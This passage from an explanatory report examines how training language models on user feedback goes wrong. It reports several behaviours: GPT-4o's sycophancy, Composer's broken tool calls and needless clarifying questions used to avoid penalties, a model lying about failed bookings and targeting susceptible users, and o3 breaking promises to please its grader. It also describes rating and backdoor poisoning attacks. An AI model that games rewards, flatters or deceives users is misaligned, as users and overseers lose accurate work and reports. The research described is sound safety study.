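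Removed facts can partly return after later edits. In the smallest model, two unrelated removals raised the average per-token probability of the right answer about the Eiffel Tower from about 0.01% to 0.8%, still far below the original 95%. A successful deletion test may therefore not hold after the next edit. The study used six facts, one edit strength and a single run per setting, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere.

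### Wrong corrections, or too many right ones

Wrong corrections and the accumulation of right ones can both ruin a model, but they call for different remedies. A single wrong correction can do damage, and a better judge of corrections can reject it. When right corrections accumulate, there may be no single one to remove, so a developer who checks them one at a time could approve them all and still end up with a collapsed model.

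A developer can check whether the last correction before a collapse or the earlier updates caused it by applying that correction to a fresh copy of the reference model, as in the tests on ROME and MEMIT. If the copy breaks too, that correction is the problem, or the method handles it badly. If the copy is unharmed, the earlier updates had already weakened the model, and checking corrections more strictly won't help. The developer then has to change how the updates work or store the corrections elsewhere.

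Accurate corrections don't always do damage as they accumulate. In Kongsilp's year-long run with true outcomes, the model probably learned from several thousand successful attempts without a lasting decline. All of them taught the same routine, so each lesson reinforced the others. Thousands of separate facts, by contrast, compete for the same weights. The customer-service lessons fall between these two cases. They were all correct, but most were about airlines, and the model lost telecom skills that nobody had corrected.

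The runs that faded by day 60 are harder to classify. At about two lessons a day, a failure rate of 2 to 10% means between 2 and 14 wrong lessons per run. These may still have contributed to the fading, since elsewhere a single wrong lesson on the first night was enough to cause a collapse.

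## User approval as the training goal: what happened in deployed products

A model can also drift when every correction is sincere and the system interprets it correctly. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, the damage began when a judge mistook polite thanks for approval. But even if users press thumbs up only for answers they like, they may like some answers that don't help them, and a model trained on their approval will give more of those.

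The argument rests on four premises:

1. Developers can measure approval cheaply, while benefit is hard to measure.
2. Some answers win more approval than their benefit to the user would justify.
3. Training that rewards approval makes such answers more common.
4. Users' next reactions are to the changed model, so the effect can feed on itself.

A model with a single number shows how this could work. Let $x$ be how agreeable the answers are, from 0 (blunt) to 1 (fawning). Suppose that users benefit most at 0.5 but also enjoy agreement for its own sake, to a degree $k$. Benefit $B$ and approval $A$ are then

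$$B(x) = 1 - (x - 0.5)^2, \qquad A(x) = B(x) + kx$$

With $k = 0.4$, approval is highest at $x = 0.7$. If training starts at 0, approval and benefit rise together until $x$ reaches 0.5. From there to 0.7, approval rises by another 0.04 while benefit falls by 0.04. A developer who compared the final model with the first would find that benefit had risen from 0.75 to 0.96, and might conclude that approval was a good goal throughout, when it was a good goal only until $x$ reached 0.5.

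### What users approve of

Approval is easy to measure. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would mark an answer with a heart. Only about 0.1% of answers get one, but across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later, though people can also return to a product that isn't good for them.

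Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, provide evidence that what users approve of can differ from what benefits them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or make personal decisions for them. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than conversations overall.

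The researchers also looked for signs that conversations had actually done harm, rather than only having the potential to. When users had apparently come to believe something false, their ratings were again above average. When they had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its judgement against their own values, their ratings were far below average, probably because many of them had already expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect benefit better when people discover the harm before they rate the conversation.

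These figures don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The problem is also uncommon. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort beliefs. Developers also don't have to train on raw clicks. When Sharma and colleagues used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were about as likely to be worrying as those picked without it.

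### More hearts, less help

Han and colleagues then trained Meta's chatbot with three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In an A/B test, they randomly gave users one of three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
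| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on the judgements of paid experts. Safety scores also fell. Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to only about 28 more per 100,000 answers.

Training can exploit a coincidence in user feedback. People often give a heart as they leave a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. Training therefore made the model say goodbye more often, sometimes when the user had only just greeted it. Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many answers with a follow-up question. The users who gave hearts to friendly farewells weren't mistaken, but they hadn't asked for shorter conversations.

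Most of the change was in tone, however. Answers became more cheerful without becoming longer, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some of those users may well have preferred a warmer chatbot. The lower helpfulness score is stronger evidence of harm, though it too is only a proxy for how much users benefited.

### ChatGPT in April 2025

OpenAI ran into the same problem on a much larger scale. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, behaviour known as sycophancy.

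OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

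A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal prefers a frank answer by 1 point and the thumbs signal prefers a flattering one by 3 points. If the total reward is

$$R = w_{\text{main}}\,r_{\text{main}} + w_{\text{thumbs}}\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

the frank answer earns more as long as the weight on thumbs is less than a third of the weight on the main signal. Just above a third, the flattering answer earns more, and training starts to favour it. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its own. Nor has it said how the model would have behaved without the thumbs data, so the episode can't show how much of the sycophancy came from them.

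Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. But the A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users preferred, and how much they used the product. The first two record approval directly, so a model that had learned to win approval without being more useful would score well on them.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial had liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about this period. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled them after A/B tests showed that users kept coming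 back.

OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but no test required for release measured it, so this drift went unmeasured.

The update had reached everyone by Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, the problem was clear from early usage and feedback, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

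Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer volunteers an early trial, give more weight to experts' impressions, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback.

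The April update can't explain everything that was happening to ChatGPT's users, because some of it began earlier. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times article, dates one of the first signs to March, when OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as nobody else had. The company also withdrew the update within days, so the episode provides no evidence about what happens when training on approval continues for many rounds.

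### A code editor that learns within hours

Cursor does train in many rounds. Its Tab model watches a programmer type and suggests the next change, which the programmer can accept with one key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they turn the reactions into a reward, using a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

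$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive when $p$ is above 25%, so training teaches the model not to make suggestions below that level. Users' reactions determine $p$, but the company chooses the threshold and therefore how many unwanted suggestions users must tolerate for each good one.

The method needs on-policy data, and releasing a version and collecting users' reactions takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these figures suggest that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Users mainly gained by having fewer bad suggestions to reject.

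In this product, what users approve is probably close to what benefits them, because programmers usually know what they were about to write and can judge a short suggestion immediately. They may still accept code with an error they haven't noticed.

Cursor's other model, Composer, carries out larger tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that turns billions of tokens of usage data into rewards, updates all the model's weights and runs a set of tests before release. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, the rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error for these figures and doesn't say how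 long the test lasted.

### Two ways around a penalty

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to open files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns −1, a model with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average from an honest attempt. A discarded example has no effect on training, which is roughly like earning 0, so the model does better by making a broken call. The reward for Tab has the same structure, with 0 for showing nothing. Tab's developers wanted the model to hold back when it was unsure, but here the user needed the task done. Cursor fixed the problem by treating broken calls as failures.

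Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, so the model edited less and less. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Developers couldn't have detected this problem from the share of edits that users keep, which might even have improved. If a model makes ten edits and users keep eight, the share is 80%. If the model then asks questions instead of making the four riskiest edits, and users keep the other six, the share rises to 100%, although users get less finished work. Developers therefore have to monitor how often the model edits as well as how often users keep its edits.

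### Do real users make gaming easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes gaming the reward more likely but also harder to get away with. They describe each attempt to cheat as "a bug report" because real users want their work done and will object, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

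That condition is in doubt. If the reward had captured what users wanted, neither the broken tool calls nor the questions that replaced edits would have improved the model's reward. Cursor noticed the questions because it was monitoring the edit rate, which was separate from the reward. Cursor doesn't say in the post how it discovered the broken tool calls.

The ChatGPT case partly supports the claim. Within two days of the full release, real use had exposed flattery that the automated tests and the small trial had missed. But the trial also had real users, and they liked the model. Users can object only to what they notice and dislike, so a programmer may soon complain about an unfinished task, but someone who enjoys flattery has no reason to.

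How often the model is updated also matters. If a problem takes two days to become clear and a new version appears every five hours, about nine more versions may follow before anyone intervenes, each trained partly on reactions to the faulty behaviour. Real users are most useful for catching problems they can see quickly. To catch other problems, the developer needs a measure that isn't part of the reward.

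### Learning which users are easy to please

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published the year before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored what might happen with less watchful users. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the users talked to the current model and rated its answers, and the researchers used KTO to train the next version on those ratings. The model had already had safety training and behaved well at the start in nearly all the tests.

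In one test, a user asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed with an error that only the model could see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the failure, and within a few rounds the model was claiming that the booking had gone through. In another test, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs, and approved of answers that encouraged them.

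Few real people would react that way, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of such users to 2%. The other 98% approved only of sound advice. The model learned to distinguish the two groups by descriptions of their character and encouraged only the susceptible users. The reward favors this behavior because a model that treats everyone the same loses the approval of one group or the other. An average over all users would hide the result, because 98% would get good answers even if every susceptible user got a harmful one. The model also scored the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

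Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and both worked poorly. Mixing in up to 75% ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking test, this stopped the lies about successful bookings. But the model then learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather, and the filter was less able to detect this harm.

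A language model played all the users in these experiments, and the researchers chose what the users would reward. The researchers themselves call another of their tests unrealistic. The results show that a model trained this way can learn to find and exploit a small susceptible group, but not how large such a group is among real users or whether a deployed model has learned to target one.

The later studies of Meta's chatbot and Claude used real users' ratings, but neither tested whether training on such ratings makes a model treat susceptible people differently. A developer could test this by sending the same requests to the model before and after the training, varying only what the conversation reveals about the user.

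### Learning to please the grader

A model that games one reward after another may have learned separate tricks, or it may have learned a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because when the grader rewards what users want, a model that serves the grader behaves the same as one that serves users.

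Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain coding style and users prefer the alternative. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If $f$ is the style and $R$ is the share of answers that use it, the measure is

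$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

A positive value means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents must state both preferences, because a model given only the grader's might reasonably infer that users share it.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the conflict was between two of the grader's rivals, the results changed comparatively little from version to version.

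They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, even though it needed that tool to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
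|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the other version when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. A model might therefore do well on an ordinary honesty test just because it believed that the test rewarded honesty.

The run used automated graders, so it isn't evidence about training on thumbs ratings or kept edits. In a product like Composer, however, users' reactions are part of what the grader scores. A model with this tendency would pursue whatever the company counts as approval, and would serve users well only as long as that measure matched what they wanted. Højmark and colleagues also warn that training against a particular misbehaviour may only teach such a model what is rewarded in that setting. So closing one loophole, as Cursor did twice, might leave the tendency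 in place.

### When the model shapes its own feedback

In the toy model at the start of this section, users' taste for agreement stayed fixed at $k = 0.4$. But people who use an agreeable assistant may come to expect agreement. Suppose that $k$ is 0.8 times the agreeableness $x$ of the model they have been using. At $x = 0.5$ this gives 0.4, as before, and training moves the model to 0.7. This raises $k$ to 0.56, so the next round moves the model to 0.78. Later rounds move it to 0.81 and 0.82, and it settles at 0.83. Benefit falls from 1 to 0.89, compared with 0.96 when tastes stayed fixed.

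Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default. If $D(\theta)$ is the data that arise while a model with weights $\theta$ is in use, retraining from scratch each time gives

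$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on an example $z$. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. The 0.83 in the toy model is a stable point in this sense, with the loss equal to minus the approval.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and curves upward by at least $\gamma$, and if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Specifically, they require $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the data can move per unit of change in the weights, and $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient changes. If users react more strongly, the model may keep jumping back and forth instead of converging.

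A model is stable if no other model would do better on the present data, but another model would produce different data. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it produces, and it can be far from the stable one.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which repeated retraining leads to the worst possible model. As an illustration, let $\theta$ be how much detail a model's answers contain, from 0 to 1, and $z$ how much detail users ask for. Suppose users ask for three quarters of the detail they are used to, so $z = 0.75\,\theta$, and the loss is $-\theta z + \tfrac12\theta^2$. At $\theta = 1$, the loss is −0.25. Retraining on current requests gives $\theta = 0.75$, which would lower the loss to −0.28 if users didn't change. Once they adapt, however, the loss rises to −0.14. Further retraining moves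 the model towards giving no detail and users towards asking for none. The loss there is 0, the highest it can be once users have adapted.

At every step, a test on current users would have favoured the new version. A short A/B test has the same weakness because it ends before people adapt. OpenAI similarly wrote that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Accurate predictions don't rule out a bad result either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a model can be stable, because its predictions match the outcomes they bring about, and still have the highest possible performative loss. If every forecast fulfils itself, for example, a forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated but turns each outcome into a coin toss, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would have made every outcome certain.

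When approval is the training goal, the performatively optimal model may be worse for users than the stable one. In the toy model, approval after users have adapted keeps rising up to $x = 1$, where benefit is only 0.75. A developer who maximised future approval would therefore teach users to enjoy flattery and then supply it. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period, as OpenAI promised, would reveal harms that users eventually regret, but it wouldn't help if the product had changed what satisfies them.

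How strongly real users adapt in this way is unknown. The players in Suhr and Artzi's game adapted to the model in ways that benefited them. Sharma and colleagues found that the worrying kinds of conversation became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or only the mix of users giving ratings had changed.

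According to the survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), researchers have extended the results on stability to neural networks and added regularisation to slow retraining and prevent large jumps. Slower retraining gives a developer more time to notice a problem, but may not change where the model ends up. In the toy model, a penalty on the distance from the previous version leaves the end point at 0.83, because the penalty disappears once the model stops moving. A penalty of $(x - 0.5)^2$, the squared distance from a fixed reference model at 0.5, moves the end point to 0.63.

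## How early, persistent and organised users can steer a shared model

The toy models of approval treated users as a single crowd. In a real product, some people react early, some react hundreds of times and some act in groups, and any of these can give a few users a large influence over the shared model. A single early vote can be enough, while repeated or group feedback depends on volume. An enthusiast who rates every answer, or a company that introduces the product to all its staff in the same week, can shift the model without meaning to.

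### When the first vote counts most

With a constant step size, later corrections outweigh early ones, but early users can still have lasting influence if their reactions determine what later users see. The Pólya urn, a standard example from probability theory, illustrates this. Suppose a system has two equally good answers to a common question, A and B, and keeps an urn with one ball for each. Whenever someone asks, it draws a ball at random, shows that answer and puts the ball back. Users approve whatever they see, and every approval adds another ball of the same kind. The system therefore shows answers in proportion to their past approval.

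If the urn holds $a$ balls for A and $b$ for B, the expected share of A after the next vote is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}\cdot\frac{a+1}{a+b+1} + \frac{b}{a+b}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b+1} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

On average, the next vote leaves A's share unchanged, so the best forecast of A's long-run share is always its present share. The forecast starts at 1/2. If the first user sees A and approves it, the urn holds two balls for A and one for B, and the forecast rises to 2/3. A vote for A after 100 evenly split votes raises it only from 0.500 to 0.505.

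In each run of the urn, the share of each kind of ball eventually settles, but at a value that depends on chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, the share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. A developer who finds that 90% of approvals go to A may conclude that users prefer it, even though the two answers are equally good.

The better option eventually dominates, but slowly. If users approve A 60% of the time and B 50% of the time, B's share shrinks toward zero in proportion to $n^{-1/6}$, where $n$ is the number of users, so halving it takes about 64 times as many users. Starting with more balls weakens the first vote, which moves the forecast only to 0.52 if there are ten of each kind. But a larger starting number also makes real differences in quality take longer to show.

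Early votes matter even more if the learner permanently drops options that look bad. Mathematicians study such learners in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) point out in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* that someone who falsifies the first few rewards can make such a learner drop the best option. The number of false rewards needed grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length. Later users can't correct the mistake because the learner never tries that option again.

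### Two hundred corrections from one person

Suppose that 1,000 people give one correction each and one other person gives 200. That person's influence on the model depends on how the developer combines the corrections.

| Method | Weight of the 200 corrections |
|---|---|
| Every correction counts equally | 17% |
| Constant step of 0.01, the 200 arrive last | 87% |
| Constant step of 0.01, the 200 arrive first | 0.004% |
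| One vote per person | 0.1% |

When a model learns from 1,200 corrections with a constant step of 0.01, the last 200 have a combined weight of $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 0.87. If those 200 come first instead, the 1,000 that follow multiply this weight by $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004.

These figures assume that everyone corrects the same thing. In practice, the other 1,000 people would mostly comment on other subjects, and one person needs little persistence to dominate a subject that hardly anyone else corrects. If only five others correct the persistent user's subject, that user makes 200 of the 205 corrections on it, or 98%. Even with one vote per person, the user would have a sixth of the votes.

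### Acting together

A limit per person doesn't stop people who coordinate. Suppose 50 users each send one correction on the same evening, after the other 1,000 corrections have arrived. In a plain average, the 50 have a combined weight of just under 5%, which is their fair share. With a constant step of 0.01, they have about 40%. One person with 50 accounts could get the same weight.

The best-known case of organised users is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours it was posting racially charged messages. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" during Tay's first 24 hours online. He said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a critical oversight for this attack.

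PCWorld reported that Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to repeat offensive phrases and that Tay had then added these to its vocabulary. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson had earlier said only that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong* noted that Tay's website promised it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. None of these statements establishes whether the conversations changed Tay's weights, added to a store of phrases, or merely got it to repeat things on request. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a developer trains a model on corrections, though it is good evidence that an organised group can make a public chatbot misbehave within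 a day.

### Teaching a model false facts with ratings

Researchers at MIT and IBM tested more directly whether someone with an ordinary account could teach a shared model something false (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, *LLM Hypnosis*, 2025, revised 2026). Such a person can write prompts and rate the answers, but the model writes every answer. The researchers worked mainly with Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked their results on a second model of similar size. In the main tests, they trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 rated examples. Of these, 10% carried hostile ratings, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users.

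The first experiment measured an upper bound by letting the attacker put finished examples straight into the training data, which no ordinary user can do. After training, the model chose the false statement in 97% of two-option questions and gave it in 93% of open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Training on ratings can therefore change what a model presents as fact, as well as its tone.

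With only an ordinary user's access, the results were weaker and more mixed.

| Subject | False or unsafe option chosen out of two | False or unsafe answer in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | Up from 5% to 51% or 65%, in two versions of the test | Almost never, with up to 5,000 examples |
| False financial news | Up from 34% to 81% | Almost never, with up to 5,000 examples |
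| Insecure program code | Up to 53% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a rise from 5% to 51% means that the model stopped rejecting the claim, but not necessarily that it came to prefer it. The 65% and 81% are better evidence of a preference. When asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model mostly returned to its earlier answers. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, the share of false answers reached 16%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that insecure code was easier to teach because the model could already write it and only had to become more likely to do so.

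When they repeated the experiment on the invented animal with DPO, the false statement appeared in 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open answers. The paper calls these effects comparable to those of KTO, but they are much smaller, so the training method may matter a good deal.

General test scores again held steady, so a developer who monitored only those would have missed the change. However, the researchers simulated the whole feedback process, without the filters a company might use. A real attacker would also need the developer to accept about 200 ratings on one obscure subject from a single account.

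### The number of bad examples matters more than their share

Hostile ratings can steer a model even when ordinary ratings far outnumber them. In the test with financial news, with 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false statement 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any hostile ratings.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 bad documents into the training text. The documents taught a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Here the behaviour was producing gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to teach the backdoor but 100 were not, although the largest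 models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is closer to learning from corrections. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 bad examples to learn to switch to German after the trigger, whether the training set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The step size mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In sets of 1,000 examples, raising the step size sixteenfold cut the number of bad examples needed from 90 to 20.

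Clean examples probably dilute the bad ones so little because they don't contradict them. None contains the trigger, so none teaches the model to behave normally after it. Hillel and colleagues explain their own results similarly, suggesting that most honest feedback concerns other subjects and pushes the weights in unrelated directions. In the linear models described earlier, tasks at right angles likewise don't undo each other. Examples that contradicted the bad ones worked far better. When Souly and colleagues trained the affected GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 examples that answered German questions in English, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%.

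They also tested the order of the examples, using Llama 3.1 8B and a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. Bad examples worked best when spread throughout training. If they all came at the beginning, later clean training mostly erased their effect. If they all came at the end, 100 were enough with a constant step size, but they had little effect if the step size had fallen close to zero by then. These results roughly match the one-number model's predictions. However, twenty bad examples could teach the backdoor before the clean training but not after it, which doesn't fit those predictions, and the researchers have no good explanation for this.

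The attacker in these experiments wrote complete training examples, which a user who only presses rating buttons can't do. But a user's rewrite is a complete example, so a product that trains on rewrites gives users nearly as much control as the attacker had.

### How much unhelpful feedback a public chatbot receives

Meta had such users in mind when it tested a chatbot on the public. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 175-billion-parameter model that adults in the United States could talk to and rate on a website. Partly because of what had happened to Tay, the team planned to filter the feedback and train on it in large batches instead of updating the model live. In an early check, paid reviewers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes.

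*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) later analysed 227,000 of the conversations. It classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter met that threshold. People who insulted or provoked the chatbot still gave fairly honest ratings. In adversarial conversations, reviewers judged 80.9% of the liked answers good, compared with 76.6% of unrated answers and 35.6% of those users had marked as off topic. A developer who discarded all feedback from rude users would lose a lot of useful information.

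The team instead filtered on the ratings themselves, using a method from Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. The method splits the ratings into several parts and predicts those in each part with a model trained on the other parts. It discards all of a user's ratings if they differ from the predictions too often. A gentler version completely removes only the worst users, then removes any of the other users' ratings that look wrong.

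Ju and colleagues tested these filters on a small simulated task, in which users label messages as safe or unsafe and a classifier learns from their labels. With honest users, the classifier had an error rate of 4%. When half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose to 31%. Filtering individual labels lowered it to 19%, and the gentler filter lowered it to 12%. Even a perfect filter would have lowered it only to 8%, not 4%, because removing the trolls' labels leaves less data to learn from.

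No filter worked against trolls who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all as safe. The error rate was 21% with ordinary training and between 21% and 38% with the filters. Ju and colleagues think this is partly because nobody else had labelled such messages correctly, so there were no correct examples from which to learn to predict the right labels. The same weakness applies to the 200 corrections on an obscure subject.

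The filter made little difference on BlenderBot's real ratings. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether an answer was good, and dropping suspicious users raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. When they trained it on about 23,000 ratings from paid reviewers instead of the public's ratings, its accuracy was 88.8%. Either trolls caused little of the error, or the filter didn't find them. The final chatbot, trained on both the public's data and the reviewers' judgements, gave good answers 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%. The studies didn't test whether errors build up when a team repeats this cycle many times.

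### Guarantees that weaken as corruption grows

In theory, combining several learners can limit the effect of a few false votes. Lykouris and colleagues run learners side by side, from fast to slow. A slow learner gets only a small random sample of the feedback, and so little of the false feedback, and it can overrule the faster ones. Regret then grows in proportion to $C$, the total amount by which someone has altered the rewards, and the method works even when $C$ isn't known in advance. The paper also proves that this proportional growth is unavoidable for any learner that does as well as possible on honest feedback.

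Later work made the bounds much tighter. According to Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, the worst-case bound of Lykouris and colleagues grows with $C\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) replaced the product with a sum. Di and colleagues obtained a similar sum for a learner that shows users two answers and asks which is better, when someone may reverse up to $C$ of the verdicts. Their bound is proportional to

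$$d\sqrt{T} + dC$$

where $d$ is the number of features that describe an answer. With a million rounds and 1,000 false verdicts, and ignoring the other factors, the product is a million and the sum is 2,000. If each round can cost at most 1, the first bound guarantees nothing and the second limits the average loss to 0.002.

Their method gives less weight to verdicts on comparisons where its estimates are still uncertain, because a false verdict does the most damage there. This also slows learning from honest users who raise unusual subjects. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) finds a similar trade-off between efficiency and robustness in gradient-based methods.

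More raters don't necessarily help. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that gets verdicts from $M$ sources in each of $K$ rounds. Each source may deviate from the ideal verdicts by a total of at most $\omega$. Up to constants and logarithms, their method has a regret of at most

$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

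and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. With 10,000 rounds, 100 sources and $\omega = 50$, this gives 10 + 50. Doubling the number of sources lowers the first part to 7 and leaves the second at 50, because averaging removes random errors but not a bias that all the sources share. Simply pooling the verdicts as if they were unbiased can be far worse, with a regret of the order of $\omega\sqrt{K}$, or 5,000.

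All these bounds add up losses over every request, so they guarantee little about rare subjects. If one request in 100,000 concerns a certain company and the model always gets it wrong, a million requests add only 10 to the regret. The learner could satisfy a bound of 2,000 and still repeat a false claim about that company every time.

### Medians, and the price of honesty

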